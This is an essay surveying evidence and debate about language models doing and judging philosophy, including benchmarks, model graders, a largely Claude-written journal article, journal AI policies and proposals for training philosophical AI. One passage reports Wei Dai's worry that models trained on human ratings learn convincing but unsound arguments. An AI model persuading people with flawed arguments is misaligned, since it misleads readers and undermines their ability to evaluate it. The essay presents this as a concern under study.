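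The researchers then asked ten models to predict how a justice would answer the main yes-or-no question in a case. The models received the facts and a profile of the philosophical leanings in the justice's earlier opinions, but not the justice's name. Without the profile, a model must score 50%, because each case has one justice on each side and the model gets the same information about both. The models averaged 62% with the profile. Gemini 3.7 Flash did best with 71%, while Claude Opus 5 got 65% and GPT-5.6 Sol got 62%.

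With profiles, the models were right about 83% of the justices who wrote for the majority, but only 41% of those who dissented. Without profiles, they sided with the majority 91% of the time, and their accuracy on dissents was only 9%. The profiles therefore helped, but most models still got most dissents wrong. All these decisions were public by 2025, so the models may have remembered who won. A better test would use cases that courts decided after the models' training ended.

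A model may also infer a justice's politics from the profile. If it guesses that a justice is conservative, it could predict many votes without applying any legal philosophy. Zheng and colleagues could test this by replacing the profile with the party of the president who appointed the justice. If the models did just as well, their success with the profile would not show that they can apply legal philosophy.

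### Can models grade philosophy?

Several of these studies used models as judges because human judgement is slow. Cooper and colleagues took 5 to 15 minutes to rate each critique of a short text. Drucker and Mahowald used Opus 4.5 to judge 3,000 counterexamples, which would have taken one person 250 hours at five minutes each.

Opus agreed with individual human raters about whether a counterexample was valid 64% of the time on average, almost as often as the raters agreed with one another (68%). When Opus disagreed with a rater, it was usually more lenient. The five raters gave 300 verdicts on the 60 counterexamples, and Opus disagreed with 108 of them. In 96 of those cases, Opus accepted a counterexample that the rater rejected.

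From these numbers, we can calculate that when Opus 4.5 rejected a counterexample, a human rater also rejected it 90% of the time (108 of 120 verdicts), but when it accepted one, a rater agreed only 47% (84 of 180). So Opus 4.5 would be useful for throwing out bad objections, but someone would still have to check the ones it accepted. Opus 4 made the same kind of mistake about Aunt Dahlia when it accepted an objection that didn't work.

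A generous judge can still rank models correctly if it is about equally generous to all of them. In *The LALA Benchmark*, Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026) found that human experts and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked 17 models almost identically on questions about language, literature and logic. But the experts and Sol graded different sets of answers, so the study doesn't show whether they would agree about any particular answer. Sol was also one of the 17 models, although the match with the human ranking suggests that it didn't favour itself much.

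Sol's task was easier than judging new philosophy, because each question's author had supplied an ideal answer and Sol only had to compare the model's answer with it. A judge of a new objection to functionalism would have no ideal answer to use.

Grading by similarity to a reference answer is especially risky for arguments. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 and other older models on 46 general tasks involving arguments, and graded the models' counterarguments by how close they were in meaning to existing ones. The paper acknowledges that automated measures like this have limits. For example, the two critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument start with the same sentence and differ mainly in which premise they fault, so a similarity measure could easily give the worthless one a high score.

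Foster and colleagues' study also provides some evidence about philosophical skill. Two philosophers helped to write the questions, and the models tested included Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some questions rest on a false assumption. For example, the models had to explain how a quoted speech by Othello shows his jealous suspicions of Desdemona, although he makes the speech before he has any. The models did best on logical relations between statements, but even the strongest struggled with ambiguity and misleading assumptions. This supports the complaint of the philosophers in China that models don't question what they are asked. Both weaknesses are serious in a judge of philosophy, who has to notice when an argument uses a word in two senses or assumes something false.

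Human judges are imperfect too. Drucker and Mahowald's study included a proposed counterexample to the definition that accusing someone means saying they did something wrong. In it, a mother tells her child, "You left the milk out again." Three of the five raters thought this was a good counterexample, one thought the definition handled it correctly, and one thought the definition was ambiguous. No model could have agreed with all five, so a model that often disagrees with one philosopher isn't necessarily a bad judge. To find out how good it is, researchers should have the philosophers discuss the cases where they disagree with the model, and count how often they change their minds after reading its reasons.

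## What happened when a journal published an article written mostly by a model?

Philosophers already test new arguments by submitting them to journals. In the summer of 2026, *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, a leading journal of moral and political philosophy, knowingly published an article that Anthropic's model Claude had mostly written. The journal banned such articles before the end of August.

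### Who did what

The byline names only Simon Goldstein, an associate professor of philosophy at the University of Hong Kong. Svensson dates the article to July, but Daily Nous dates it to August, when Goldstein explained how he had made it. In a guest post on Daily Nous, *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein compared himself to a "heavy-handed supervisor" writing with a doctoral student. He supplied the thesis, narrowed the topic, developed some of the arguments, edited some of Claude's writing, corrected some errors and approved the drafts, while Claude did the rest of the work.

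Goldstein disclosed Claude's role, thanking it in the acknowledgments and including a report on how the two had worked. According to Svensson, the editor in chief, Jason Brennan of Georgetown University, explained in an email that Claude is not a co-author because Wiley, the journal's publisher, does not let anyone list an AI system as an author.

The journal *Ethics* has a similar rule because authors must take responsibility for what they assert, argue and cite, and an AI tool can't. The reason is sensible, and Goldstein can take responsibility for this article, but the odd result is that he is the only named author of a paper he mostly didn't write. Readers also use a byline to see who deserves credit for a paper. In many of the fields where supervisors work as Goldstein did, the student who writes the paper is listed first.

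### The reaction and the ban

Goldstein's post also gave philosophers eight tips on working with AI. He said his goal was "to discover new, important truths" and that using AI well leads to more of them. By late September the post had more than 340 comments, which Svensson describes as either furious or ecstatic. Some commenters agreed that philosophers should use whatever helps them find the truth. Others wanted to quit their jobs, move to the forest and write slowly with pen and paper. Many people also complained that the article was wordy, complicated and clumsy, which Svensson notes is an old problem in philosophy.

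On 24 August a post on Leiter Reports (2026) attacked philosophers' enthusiasm for AI more generally. Someone had welcomed AI taking over the "stupid grunt work" of research, and the post objected that graduate students earn some of their meagre income from this work. It also complained that philosophers in the most prestigious departments, with perhaps two dozen colleagues to talk to, had decided that the best way to do philosophy was alone in a room with a chatbot.

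Brennan, like Goldstein, had called the article an experiment. In *Philosophically speaking*, Linacre (2026) quotes him as saying that it was reasonable to ask whether journals should require more prominent disclosure, and that the comments might inform the journal's policy. They seem to have done so quickly. Daily Nous reports in *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* that the associate editor Seth Lazar, who co-wrote the defence of models' moral reasoning against MoReBench, shared the new policy less than two weeks after Goldstein's post.

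The editors reasoned that journals both spread new knowledge and help identify talented researchers. People have many other ways to share knowledge but few ways to show talent, by which the editors mean roughly what someone can do alone or with other researchers. This reasoning would apply equally to a brilliant article, so it doesn't imply that Claude's was bad.

In 2023 an essay on the Blog of the APA, *Suppose AI Publishes in Phil Review. What Then?*, asked what it would mean for the future of philosophy if an AI published in the *Philosophical Review*, another leading journal. It answered "Nothing." It is too early to judge that prediction, but a comparable journal responded to such an article by changing its rules within weeks.

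### What the article shows about Claude

The article is some evidence of philosophical skill, since *Philosophy & Public Affairs* rejects the great majority of what it receives. But the skill belongs partly to Goldstein. Finding a thesis that is new, interesting and defensible is a large part of writing a philosophy article, and Claude started with one. Goldstein also noticed and corrected Claude's errors. How much his corrections matter depends on the errors, because a wrong page number is much less serious than an invalid step in the main argument.

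The editors also knew how Goldstein had produced the article, so their decision is weaker evidence of its quality than a blind rating would be. Linacre, who works for a company that indexes journals, writes that the editors published it to spark debate. If so, the article had an advantage over an equally good one by a graduate student.

Philosophers who see a lot of AI writing disagree about how good it is. In a discussion under Daily Nous' *If You Think You're Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?* (2026), Daniel Greco, who sees submissions as both an editor and a referee, said he had not yet seen a paper that he thought was good but looked like AI. The ones he suspected went on for pages while saying very little, or had other serious problems. But he could only report on papers that made him suspicious, and a good paper written by a model and edited by a careful philosopher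 might not have.

Jonathan Weisberg, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, is much more impressed. *Philosophy Fumbles the Bag* (Downes, 2026) quotes his claim that with a little human guidance, anyone can produce in a few hours the kind of paper that makes up 95% of what philosophers publish. Lazar's view seems to lie in between. He wrote in a statement, which *New* (Weinberg, 2026) reproduced in October, that AI systems can produce a "superficially-plausible" philosophy paper in one attempt.

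Goldstein's article can't settle this, because it shows only what Claude did with a lot of help from a professional. A better test would be to give referees Claude's first draft and the final version, without telling them that AI had written either. If they thought both deserved publication, Claude would deserve most of the credit. If they accepted only the final version, that would suggest Goldstein's corrections and arguments had made it publishable.

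### The case for publishing machine-written papers

The editors' decision conflicts with the position Eva, Hadsell and Huitt take in *Publishing Robots*, a draft written when Google's chatbot was called Bard. They leave open whether AI can write excellent philosophy and ask what journals should do once it can.

1. The main purpose of a philosophy journal is to spread excellent philosophy.
2. An excellent paper by an AI would serve this purpose as well as one by a person.
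3. So journals should strongly consider publishing it.

Eva and colleagues support the first premise with the case of Bob, who wakes up to find that he has written an excellent paper in his sleep. He sends it to a journal and explains in the cover letter what happened. They expect most readers to think that the journal should publish it. They think the same would be true if Bob had produced the paper by throwing his laptop down the stairs.

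They also consider the objection that hiring committees rely on publications. Suppose Bob is a terrible philosopher when awake but beats a better candidate, Maria, to a job because of the papers he wrote in his sleep. Eva and colleagues regard this as the committee's problem. Editors don't ask how a paper will affect its author's career, and they wouldn't reject an undergraduate's excellent term paper because it might make her famous. They add that journals would still exist in a utopia where nobody needed a job.

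The editors of *Philosophy & Public Affairs* have a good answer to this. A profession can cope with one Bob, but if every candidate can get a publishable paper from a chatbot in an afternoon, committees will learn very little from anyone's publications, including those of people who wrote their own papers. Editors can ignore careers when they judge a single paper and still consider them when they make a rule for all papers. The utopia shows only that journals have another purpose, not that this purpose matters more in a world where philosophers need jobs.

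The editors' claim that people have many other ways to share new knowledge is less convincing. Anyone can post a paper online, but readers need help to find the good ones. Noichl (2026), in *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, reports that AI-generated text is increasingly clogging philosophy's preprint servers, where authors post papers before peer review, so an excellent paper by Claude could easily go unread there.

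Not everyone thinks credentials are worth protecting. Weisberg writes that if language models destroyed the journal system, philosophers would lose little more than "a few weak heuristics for assessing CVs quickly". But without those heuristics, committees might rely even more on the fame of a candidate's university, which is probably a worse guide.

Eva and colleagues expect AI to be particularly good at noticing when philosophers are talking past one another, finding relevant research in other fields, surveying literatures too large for one person, and proving results in formal areas such as decision theory. They compare this to chess, where programs that beat every human player have helped people play better.

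### Sponsors

Eva and colleagues propose that every AI-written paper should have a human sponsor, to keep people involved. In their example, two logicians, Laura and Bill, ask an AI to survey a large literature in an original way. They check the result and its citations as carefully as they would their own work, then submit it as an AI paper and vouch for it. Referees then judge it as usual. The byline could be "Bard via Laura and Bill", which would describe the paper's authorship more accurately than the byline on Goldstein's article does.

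A sponsor does less than Goldstein did but more than a custodian in the AI Philosophy Competition, who only has to provide a name and handle correspondence. Eva and colleagues also want human referees, because they worry that philosophy written and judged only by AI could drift away from anything people care about.

They strongly recommend limiting AI papers so that journals aren't overwhelmed. A journal could review only a certain number each year, let each philosopher sponsor only one a year, or require at least three sponsors for each paper. It could also bar sponsors from submitting their own work to the journal for a year. But these limits apply only to people who admit that AI wrote the paper. A philosopher who would lose a year of submissions by sponsoring Claude's paper has a strong reason to pass it off as their own.

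### Human authorship as evidence

Eric Schwitzgebel, who helped run the Dennett experiment, thinks journals should reject AI-written submissions. In *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, published in Daily Nous, he agrees that an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who wrote it, but argues that readers lack the time and expertise to check every argument. They therefore also need evidence about which arguments deserve their attention, such as who wrote a paper and which journal published it.

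Schwitzgebel thinks that when experts write, their choice of words reflects what they know about the subject, often in ways they don't notice. An expert who approves a model's draft contributes much less, because it is easy to accept a word that is only approximately right. Expert authorship is therefore better evidence than expert approval that a text is worth reading. He doesn't object to every use of language models in philosophy.

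If he is right, a sponsor's word is less reliable than an author's, because sponsors vouch for a paper by reading and approving it. A commenter called Meme described an experience that fits this. Before AI, Meme assumed that a difficult passage would eventually make sense and be worth the effort, but had no confidence that a difficult passage by Claude made sense at all.

The argument depends on Schwitzgebel's claim that human experts "think differently and better than LLMs". Another commenter called the claim self-satisfied, and it may not stay true. In Meng and colleagues' small study, raters already preferred GPT-4.5's short answers to those of professors. If models came to write better papers than experts, a model's authorship would be a reason to read a paper. The ban at *Philosophy & Public Affairs* doesn't depend on experts being better than models, because a paper written by a better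 model would still not show that the person using it was talented.

Dale Miller raised a different objection. He argued that human authorship might help someone choose among unpublished papers on the internet, but that publication in *Ethics* is already such strong evidence of quality that it hardly matters who wrote the paper. A commenter called Grumpy Logician replied that published papers vary dramatically in quality, even at some top journals, and that authors have usually thought about the topic far more deeply than the referees.

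This disagreement depends on how often the journal accepts bad papers, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 30% of experts' submissions are good enough to be worth reading, but only 5% of models' submissions are. The journal accepts half of the good papers and 2% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 papers by experts, it publishes 150 good ones and 14 bad ones, so 91% of those it publishes are good. Out of 1,000 papers by models, it publishes 25 good ones and 19 bad ones, so only 57% are good. A reader would therefore still want to know whether an expert or a model wrote a published paper. But if the journal accepted only 0.2% of the bad papers, the figures would be 99% and 93%, and Miller would be nearly right.

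Even if referees make a lot of mistakes, that is a better reason to label AI-written papers than to reject them. A label would give readers the evidence Schwitzgebel wants them to have. A journal could also hold AI papers to a higher standard, so that its name would still be a good sign of quality.

Matthew Braham asked whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, would not be worth reading if an AI had found it. Soon afterwards, in November 2026, Levent Alpöge released such a proof, found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was clearly worth reading, but a computer had checked every step, so mathematicians could know it was correct without knowing who had written it. Braham also imagined an AI with a convincing answer to the problem of consciousness. No program could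 check that answer, so readers would have more use for other evidence about its quality, including who wrote it.

### Rules that depend on honesty

Journals can't label, limit or ban AI-written papers unless they know which papers those are. Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy* reproduces the rules that the journal *Ethics* announced in December 2025. Authors must disclose which AI tools they took text, images or other content from, and how they used those tools. An author who gets an objection from ChatGPT must say so, and may also have to find the philosopher whose work it came from. Referees may not use AI to assess a submission or write any part of a report. Anyone who breaks the rules may lose the right to submit or review papers.

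The rules at *Ethics* are milder than some readers first thought. Douglas Portmore, the editor in chief, said that authors may use ChatGPT to reword their own sentences without mentioning it, just as they may use a thesaurus. But when Kenny Easwaran said he had used code from Claude to draw the diagrams in a published paper, Portmore thought the policy called for disclosure. Martin Peterson asked about a philosopher who could solve an urgent problem only by having an AI check an argument too complex for any person to follow. *Ethics* would refuse the paper if it listed the AI as a co-author. Presumably the philosopher could still submit it as sole author and disclose the AI's part, as Goldstein did.

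Other journals are stricter. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics Journal's *AI policy added to KIEJ submission guidelines* requires authors to confirm that generative AI has not contributed to the content, style or citations of their papers, and the journal may publicly retract papers if it has. Rewording a sentence with ChatGPT, which Portmore allows, would apparently break this rule. An author who had done so in a paper that *Ethics* rejected could therefore violate it by submitting the same paper to KIEJ and signing the confirmation.

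Journals increasingly require authors to disclose help from AI, but Loi (2025), in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy*, points out that doing so damages their reputations, especially if they had a lot of help. This undermines the rules, because authors have the most reason to hide AI's help when it was extensive, which is also when readers have the most reason to want to know about it. Goldstein disclosed what he had done, and hundreds of comments followed, some of them furious. If he had said nothing, he would probably have published the article without complaints.

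There is some evidence that authors do use AI without disclosing it. A commenter on Schwitzgebel's argument cites a study by He and Bu in which only 76 of 75,000 papers disclosed AI assistance. Some of the other papers were presumably written without AI assistance, but it is hard to believe that nearly all of them were.

Eli Alshanetsky agrees with Schwitzgebel that an expert's choice of words is valuable, but thinks journals can't fairly require human writing without a public way to verify it. Editors would have to rely on authors' promises and their own sense of what sounds human. This would favour authors they already trust and make peer review less anonymous. Rules against plagiarism work better because an editor can find the original text. Another commenter, Jessie Ewesmont, replied that editors can still reject the clear cases, and that a public rule will deter some people.

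Detection software may help with the unclear cases. Noichl thinks it was very unreliable about three years ago, but that the best systems now seem fairly reliable. He applied one to a sample of 11,954 published philosophy papers. But a detector can only examine the wording, so it might flag a paper whose ideas all came from a person and miss one in which a person wrote up Claude's thesis and arguments. Help with the thesis and arguments matters more than help with the wording when judging a philosopher's talent.

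Schuklenk (2026), in *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, proposes that editors stop trying to determine who or what wrote a paper. Schuklenk has edited the journal *Bioethics* for 25 years and reports that submissions to academic journals are growing exponentially because AI makes papers quick to draft. Editors who stopped checking authorship would have more time to judge whether a paper was any good. But they would also have to read many more papers, and hiring committees would learn less about authors from the editors' decisions.

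The Marc Sanders Foundation hopes that the profession can agree on a coordinated response to the use of AI in research. *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* (Weinberg 2026) reports that the foundation will hold a conference at New York University in April 2027, with the editors of *Ethics*, *Philosophy & Public Affairs* and several other leading journals. Easwaran doubts that such a large and diverse profession can or should coordinate, and would prefer smaller groups of philosophers to try different rules. Another commenter also doubted that the profession could coordinate.

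## Will further training make networks good at philosophy?

Schwitzgebel's reason for rejecting AI-written papers would disappear if models came to write better philosophy than experts do. In 2022 Roman Leventov suggested that developers could program most philosophical methods by training language models on the philosophical literature and linking several of them, so that one proposed an argument and others criticised and revised it. He seriously wondered whether leading models of the time, such as Google's PaLM, could already write superhuman philosophy if used this way, meaning philosophy that people would find harder to criticise than anything already written on the topic. A Google employee who worked with language models replied that they couldn't, and weren't close.

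Leventov's standard was also a poor one, because a text can be hard to criticise simply because it says very little.

Takeshita and Matsuda (2026), in *AI哲学者* (Japanese for "AI philosopher"), built something close to what he described. Their system reads a philosophy paper, generates five possible commentaries, rates them and develops the best one into an article of 3,000 to 4,000 words, criticising and revising its own work at each stage. They ran it on one of their own papers, five times with each of three OpenAI models. A commentary by GPT-5.2, the newest of the three, cost about a dollar. When GPT-5.2 scored the commentaries, it gave its own the highest average, above 85 out of 100. GPT-5 preferred them too, so the result was not just due to GPT-5.2's bias towards its own output.

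Takeshita and Matsuda thought the summaries of their paper were about as good as a human researcher's, but that the criticism was sometimes shallow. GPT-5.2 produced much the same criticism in all five runs, that the paper's proposal did not solve the problem it raised. The weakest model, GPT-5-mini, produced more varied ideas. Perhaps GPT-5.2's repeated criticism identified the paper's real weakness. No philosopher scored the commentaries blind, so the rising scores are only weak evidence that newer models are better at philosophy.

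### Philosophy as a by-product

The essay by Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, makes a more general case for optimism. One of its arguments is that philosophy doesn't require laboratory work. A model can work on Newcomb's problem without running an experiment, whereas a model that designs drugs has to wait for people to test them. Adelstein admits that this only suggests models would make progress quickly if they had the ability.

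The main argument compares training with evolution. Evolution favored people who had more children, and being right about philosophical questions such as Newcomb's problem did not help them do so. But evolution also made people generally intelligent, which enabled them to do philosophy. They know things that no experiment could confirm, such as that the universe did not begin five minutes ago with every appearance of being old. Bentham's Bulldog thinks they have also learned some harder truths, for instance that average utilitarianism is false. On this theory, the best world is the one with the highest average well-being, so the birth of a happy person makes the world worse if everyone else is even happier. If evolution produced philosophical ability by accident, training might produce it too, especially if developers aim for it.

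This is a good reason to think that training could produce some philosophical ability, but it gives little indication of how much. People have been intelligent for a long time and still disagree about free will. The essay also concedes that intelligence might only make a thinker's beliefs more consistent. Someone who starts out certain that only their own pleasure matters could become perfectly consistent and stay just as selfish.

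The essay adds that future AI systems could invent better ways to train philosophers than anyone has thought of yet, including ways to train conscious philosophers if some questions require consciousness. But someone would still have to recognise that a method had worked.

*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, a post from April 2026, offers a different argument for optimism. Williamson, a former professor of logic at Oxford, thinks that philosophy is a science, no more different from the other sciences than they are from one another, and that it advances through small contributions by thousands of researchers rather than visionary leaps. The post argues that, if he is right, AI that could automate the other sciences should also be able to automate philosophy, with many copies working on small problems at once. But the post also suggests that Williamson is wrong. Even if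 he is right, sciences differ in how easily people can check an answer, which matters a great deal for training.

### The argument from scale

In *AI for Philosophy* (2026), Strohmaier, a philosopher and computer scientist at Cambridge, makes a narrower argument that assumes no better technology than AI companies already have. The argument starts from the fact that philosophical questions depend on one another. A question in metaphysics may depend on claims about language, knowledge and physics. One person can't master all the relevant literature, but many AI agents could search it, translate published theories into formal language and use software to look for counterexamples.

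For example, suppose a metaphysician assumes that everything is part of itself, that two different things are never parts of each other, and that a part of a part is a part of the whole. The metaphysician concludes that any two things make up a third. A program could refute the argument by describing a world with only two things, neither part of the other. All three assumptions are true there, but nothing has both things as parts. This proves that the metaphysician needs another assumption, though it leaves open whether your nose and the Eiffel Tower make up a third thing.

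Strohmaier admits that there is still no well-documented case of an AI system solving a philosophical problem. He expects AI to make the most progress in decision theory, formal epistemology and axiomatic metaphysics, which uses axioms to study subjects like parts and wholes. In other areas, he thinks AI can at least work out which combinations of views are consistent.

Noichl built a small version of this for *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, a prize-winning 2024 essay. He used GPT-4o to extract 6,059 positions from 1,025 papers on the philosophy of AI and record whether each paper argued for or against them. He then mapped the results. Defenders and critics of the Chinese room argument, for instance, formed separate groups close together. Noichl proposed such maps because he doubted that models like those of 2024 would write interesting philosophy on their own. As an example of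 their odd failures, he mentioned that they couldn't reliably answer which European countries begin with Q. When he used a newer model to check the essay for typos weeks later, its output included the correct answer, which is that there are none.

The links between questions also make mistakes more likely to spread. If a conclusion depends on ten steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it gets all ten right only about 35% of the time. A program can catch a mistake in a formal step, but not in a claim about what Kant meant by freedom. Strohmaier also expects results to improve as people spend more on computing, because there are always more counterexamples to consider. But in Drucker and Mahowald's experiment, more rounds of counterexamples soon stopped improving the results.

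### Why mathematics is easier to train

Mathematicians, unlike philosophers, already have a program that can check whether a model's argument works. In the language Lean, a proof is a piece of code, and a computer accepts it only if every step follows. So Lean can mark thousands of attempts during post-training without anyone having to read them. Training this way has worked very well. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (October 2026) that AI had become "remarkably good at proving theorems", and the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

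Mathematicians can usually agree that something is a mistake, even without Lean. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October came with Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. Philosophers would probably take longer to agree that three papers on free will should be retracted.

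Some parts of philosophy do resemble mathematics. Population ethics, which asks how to compare worlds with different numbers of people, is a good example. Consider three worlds, where a life at level 1 is only just worth living:

| World | People | Well-being |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million | 100 each |
| B | the same 1 million, plus 99 million more | 101 each for the first group, 1 each for the second |
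| C | the same 100 million as in B | 3 each |

B seems better than A, because everyone in A is better off and the extra people have lives worth living. C seems better than B, because it has the same people, more total well-being and no inequality. So C should be better than A, but most people think it is worse, because everyone's life in it is only barely good. This is a version of a puzzle by the philosopher Derek Parfit, and others have since proved much more general theorems of the same kind.

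A computer can prove that these judgements conflict, but not which of them we should give up. Similarly, a program could check a calculation of what evidential decision theory recommends in Newcomb's problem, but not whether the theory is correct. So training on checkable problems could make models excellent at working out what a theory implies and which claims are inconsistent, without making them any better at choosing between theories. Someone also has to choose which claims are worth investigating, since there are endless valid proofs that nobody has a reason to care about.

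### Six fingers

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, thinks the problem is worse than the lack of a checking program. His *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (January 2024) compares philosophy with drawing hands. Image generators of the time often drew people with four or six fingers, partly because their training data contained few clear pictures of hands and many poor ones. Developers could solve this problem because anyone can spot a sixth finger, people understand the anatomy of hands, and it is easy to photograph more of them.

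Dai argued that good examples of philosophy are also scarce but that, unlike with hands, nobody can quickly produce many more, state the principles behind them, or easily tell how much a model has improved. His account of hands has held up well so far, since image generators did become much better at drawing them.

The lack of stated principles seems the least serious of these problems. A commenter on *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* points out that set theory gives a formal account of mathematics, and that Solomonoff induction, a mathematical method of prediction that favours simpler hypotheses, gives one of science. Philosophy has no such account. But mathematicians proved theorems for more than two thousand years before set theory, and networks learned to recognise faces and translate jokes from examples, though nobody could have written down the rules.

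It matters much more whether people can recognise good philosophy. One reader of Dai's post thought that people could at least recognise bad philosophy, and so would not hand power to models that were bad at philosophy, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. Dai replied that AI systems would learn to be persuasive, and that people wouldn't know how to defend themselves against convincing but bad arguments. Training on human ratings could easily teach models to make such arguments, because it rewards an argument with a flaw that raters miss as much as a sound one.

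Still, people can often tell whether an argument works. Raters who disagree about ethics could agree that one objection to the Aunt Dahlia argument was worthless and the other was excellent. So there is some good training material, but not much, and it mostly concerns the quality of arguments rather than the truth of their conclusions.

Other proposals face the same difficulty. *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, from the research group AI Impacts, summarises a prize-winning entry in which Chris Leong compared ways to make AI wise. Developers could train a model to imitate people they consider wise, reward it based on human feedback, or work out the principles of wisdom and build a system on them. The first two methods require someone who can recognise wisdom, and the third requires a theory of what wisdom is.

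Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, is more optimistic in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. He thinks sufficiently advanced AI will probably be capable of good philosophy by default, and worries more about whether it will be disposed to do it. He describes philosophy partly as a way of extending concepts to unfamiliar cases. For example, people with moral views about how to treat one another have to work out whether they may use pigs in medical experiments. Carlsmith suspects there may be no single correct way to extend their views to pigs, only ways that people would or wouldn't endorse. If so, teaching a model philosophy might be more like bringing it up in a culture than teaching it mathematics.

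If Carlsmith is right, the correct standard for some of philosophy is what people would approve of after careful reflection. But the ratings developers collect for training can only come from people as they are now.

### Models that grade their successors

Bentham's Bulldog proposes an "escalating ladder". Philosophers would grade models on how well they reason, not on whether they reach the conclusions the philosophers favour, and developers would train the models to get better grades. This should eventually produce models somewhat better than most philosophers. Those models would grade the next generation, which would grade the one after that.

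The ladder works only if graders can recognise philosophy that is better than their own. People often can, since many readers who could never have written Parfit's books can tell that they are very good. But it is much easier to recognise a good objection to a theory than to tell that there are none left. To be sure there are none left, a grader would have to look for them, which is mostly what doing philosophy is. Similarly, a chess player can see at once that a move loses the queen, but can't confirm that a move is best without working through the others.

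Chess programs have improved over successive generations by playing against themselves, but the rules of chess decided who won each game, so a program could not improve its results by learning bad judgment. In philosophy, only the previous generation would score each new one, so training would also reward answers that the previous generation wrongly accepted. When Claude Opus 4.5 accepted a counterexample, human raters agreed less than half the time. A model trained to write counterexamples that it accepts would learn to write bad ones as well as good ones.

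Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, who interviewed Adelstein for a podcast, also doubted that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works well enough.

Researchers could test the graders at each stage by planting subtle mistakes in good arguments and seeing whether the graders find them. The researchers would know the answers because they planted the mistakes. This would expose a careless grader, but a grader could pass and still miss kinds of mistakes that no person would think to plant.

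Even perfect graders might not lead networks to the truth. The essay accepts that the ideal Kantian may be neither a better nor a worse philosopher than the ideal utilitarian. If so, training that rewards only good reasoning could produce skilled defenders of both views but no way to choose between the two.

### Trusting the methods that work elsewhere

The essay describes another plan, by the researcher Carl Shulman, as arguably the most promising. Developers would build several superintelligent systems, each with its own "epistemic constitution", a set of principles for forming beliefs. One constitution might give a lot of weight to intuitions about particular cases, and another might give more weight to simple theories, even when they fit those intuitions less well. The developers would test the systems on checkable questions in mathematics, science and forecasting, and then ask the one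 that did best about philosophy.

Training networks to forecast would probably remove some bad habits. People tend to ignore scale, for example, and may care hardly more about 2,000 deaths than about 200. A system that ignored scale would make poor forecasts, and probably poor moral judgements for the same reason.

But a method that works in science may not work in ethics. Most people intuitively expect a heavy stone to fall much faster than a light one, and experiments proved them wrong. A system that gave intuitions little weight might therefore do well in physics and win the contest. It might then also give little weight to the intuition that torturing people for fun is wrong, although ethics has no experiments to rely on instead. A cleverer constitution might tell the system to distrust intuitions only when experiments are available, but then the system's success in physics would be no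 evidence that it handled moral intuitions well. The essay acknowledges this problem and allows that a system may reach the right moral views only if it starts from the right intuitions.

The evidence from current models is also discouraging. The reasoning modes that help them so much in mathematics usually didn't help them judge arguments. Training on a game with a checkable score pushed Kimi towards causal decision theory without giving it a better argument.

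Researchers could try the plan on questions that used to be philosophical. Around 1900, for example, the physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach still refused to accept that atoms were real. Researchers could have models trained only on older texts argue about atoms under different constitutions, and see which constitutions led to the right answer. The test would be fair but not decisive, because the questions that remain in philosophy are those nobody has found a way to check, and they may need a different kind of reasoning.

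### When models agree

Bentham's Bulldog also suggests training several models, or combining several of these plans, and trusting the answers on which they converge, reasoning that systems that track the truth should reach the same answers. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they make the same mistakes.

Suppose that five models each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time and that their mistakes are independent. We have no idea whether the answer to a particular question is yes or no, so we start at 0.5. Then all five say yes. The chance that all five are right about a question is 0.7⁵, or about 0.168, and the chance that all five are wrong is 0.3⁵, or about 0.002. Our confidence in yes should therefore rise to

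0.168 ÷ (0.168 + 0.002) ≈ 0.99.

Now suppose the models share all their errors, perhaps because they learned their answers from the same books. Then five answers are no better evidence than one, and our confidence should rise only to 0.7.

Even a little sharing can make agreement among models much weaker evidence. Suppose five models answer independently on nine questions out of ten, but on the tenth they all repeat a common source that is right 70% of the time. If all five answer yes and we can't tell which kind of question it is, we should be only about 87% confident that they are right. If they repeat a common source on half the questions, our confidence should be about 74%.

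The assumption that each model is right 70% of the time also matters. If a bias in their training made each right only 40% of the time, five independent votes for yes should lower our confidence to about 12%. We could measure how often the models are right in mathematics by giving them problems with known answers, but we usually can't do this in philosophy, so we may not know whether their agreement should make us more confident or less.

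Current models are far from independent of one another. They learn from many of the same websites and books, and in Shi and Haupt's study they greatly overstated how similar philosophers are. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both consistently preferred functional decision theory, but their agreement may be little stronger as evidence for the theory than one model's preference would be.

Developers could make the votes more independent by training models on texts from different philosophical traditions, though there may not be enough text from any one tradition to train a large model. If models with little in common still agreed about free will, their agreement would be much stronger evidence. If they disagreed, we would know that some of them were wrong, unless Carlsmith's point applies and the question has no single correct answer.

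### Putting every premise on record

Agreement would matter less if people could follow a model's reasoning for themselves. David Manley, a philosopher who judged the AI Impacts competition, questioned whether anyone should want systems whose apparently deep insights people trust but whose reasoning they can't see.

Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are building Pensatura, a system that keeps its reasoning visible. In an earlier article, they argued that AI could affect philosophy as much as the invention of writing did, but they had in mind tools that support human philosophers. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay 2026) describes a prototype of Pensatura, which is meant to do the philosophy itself.

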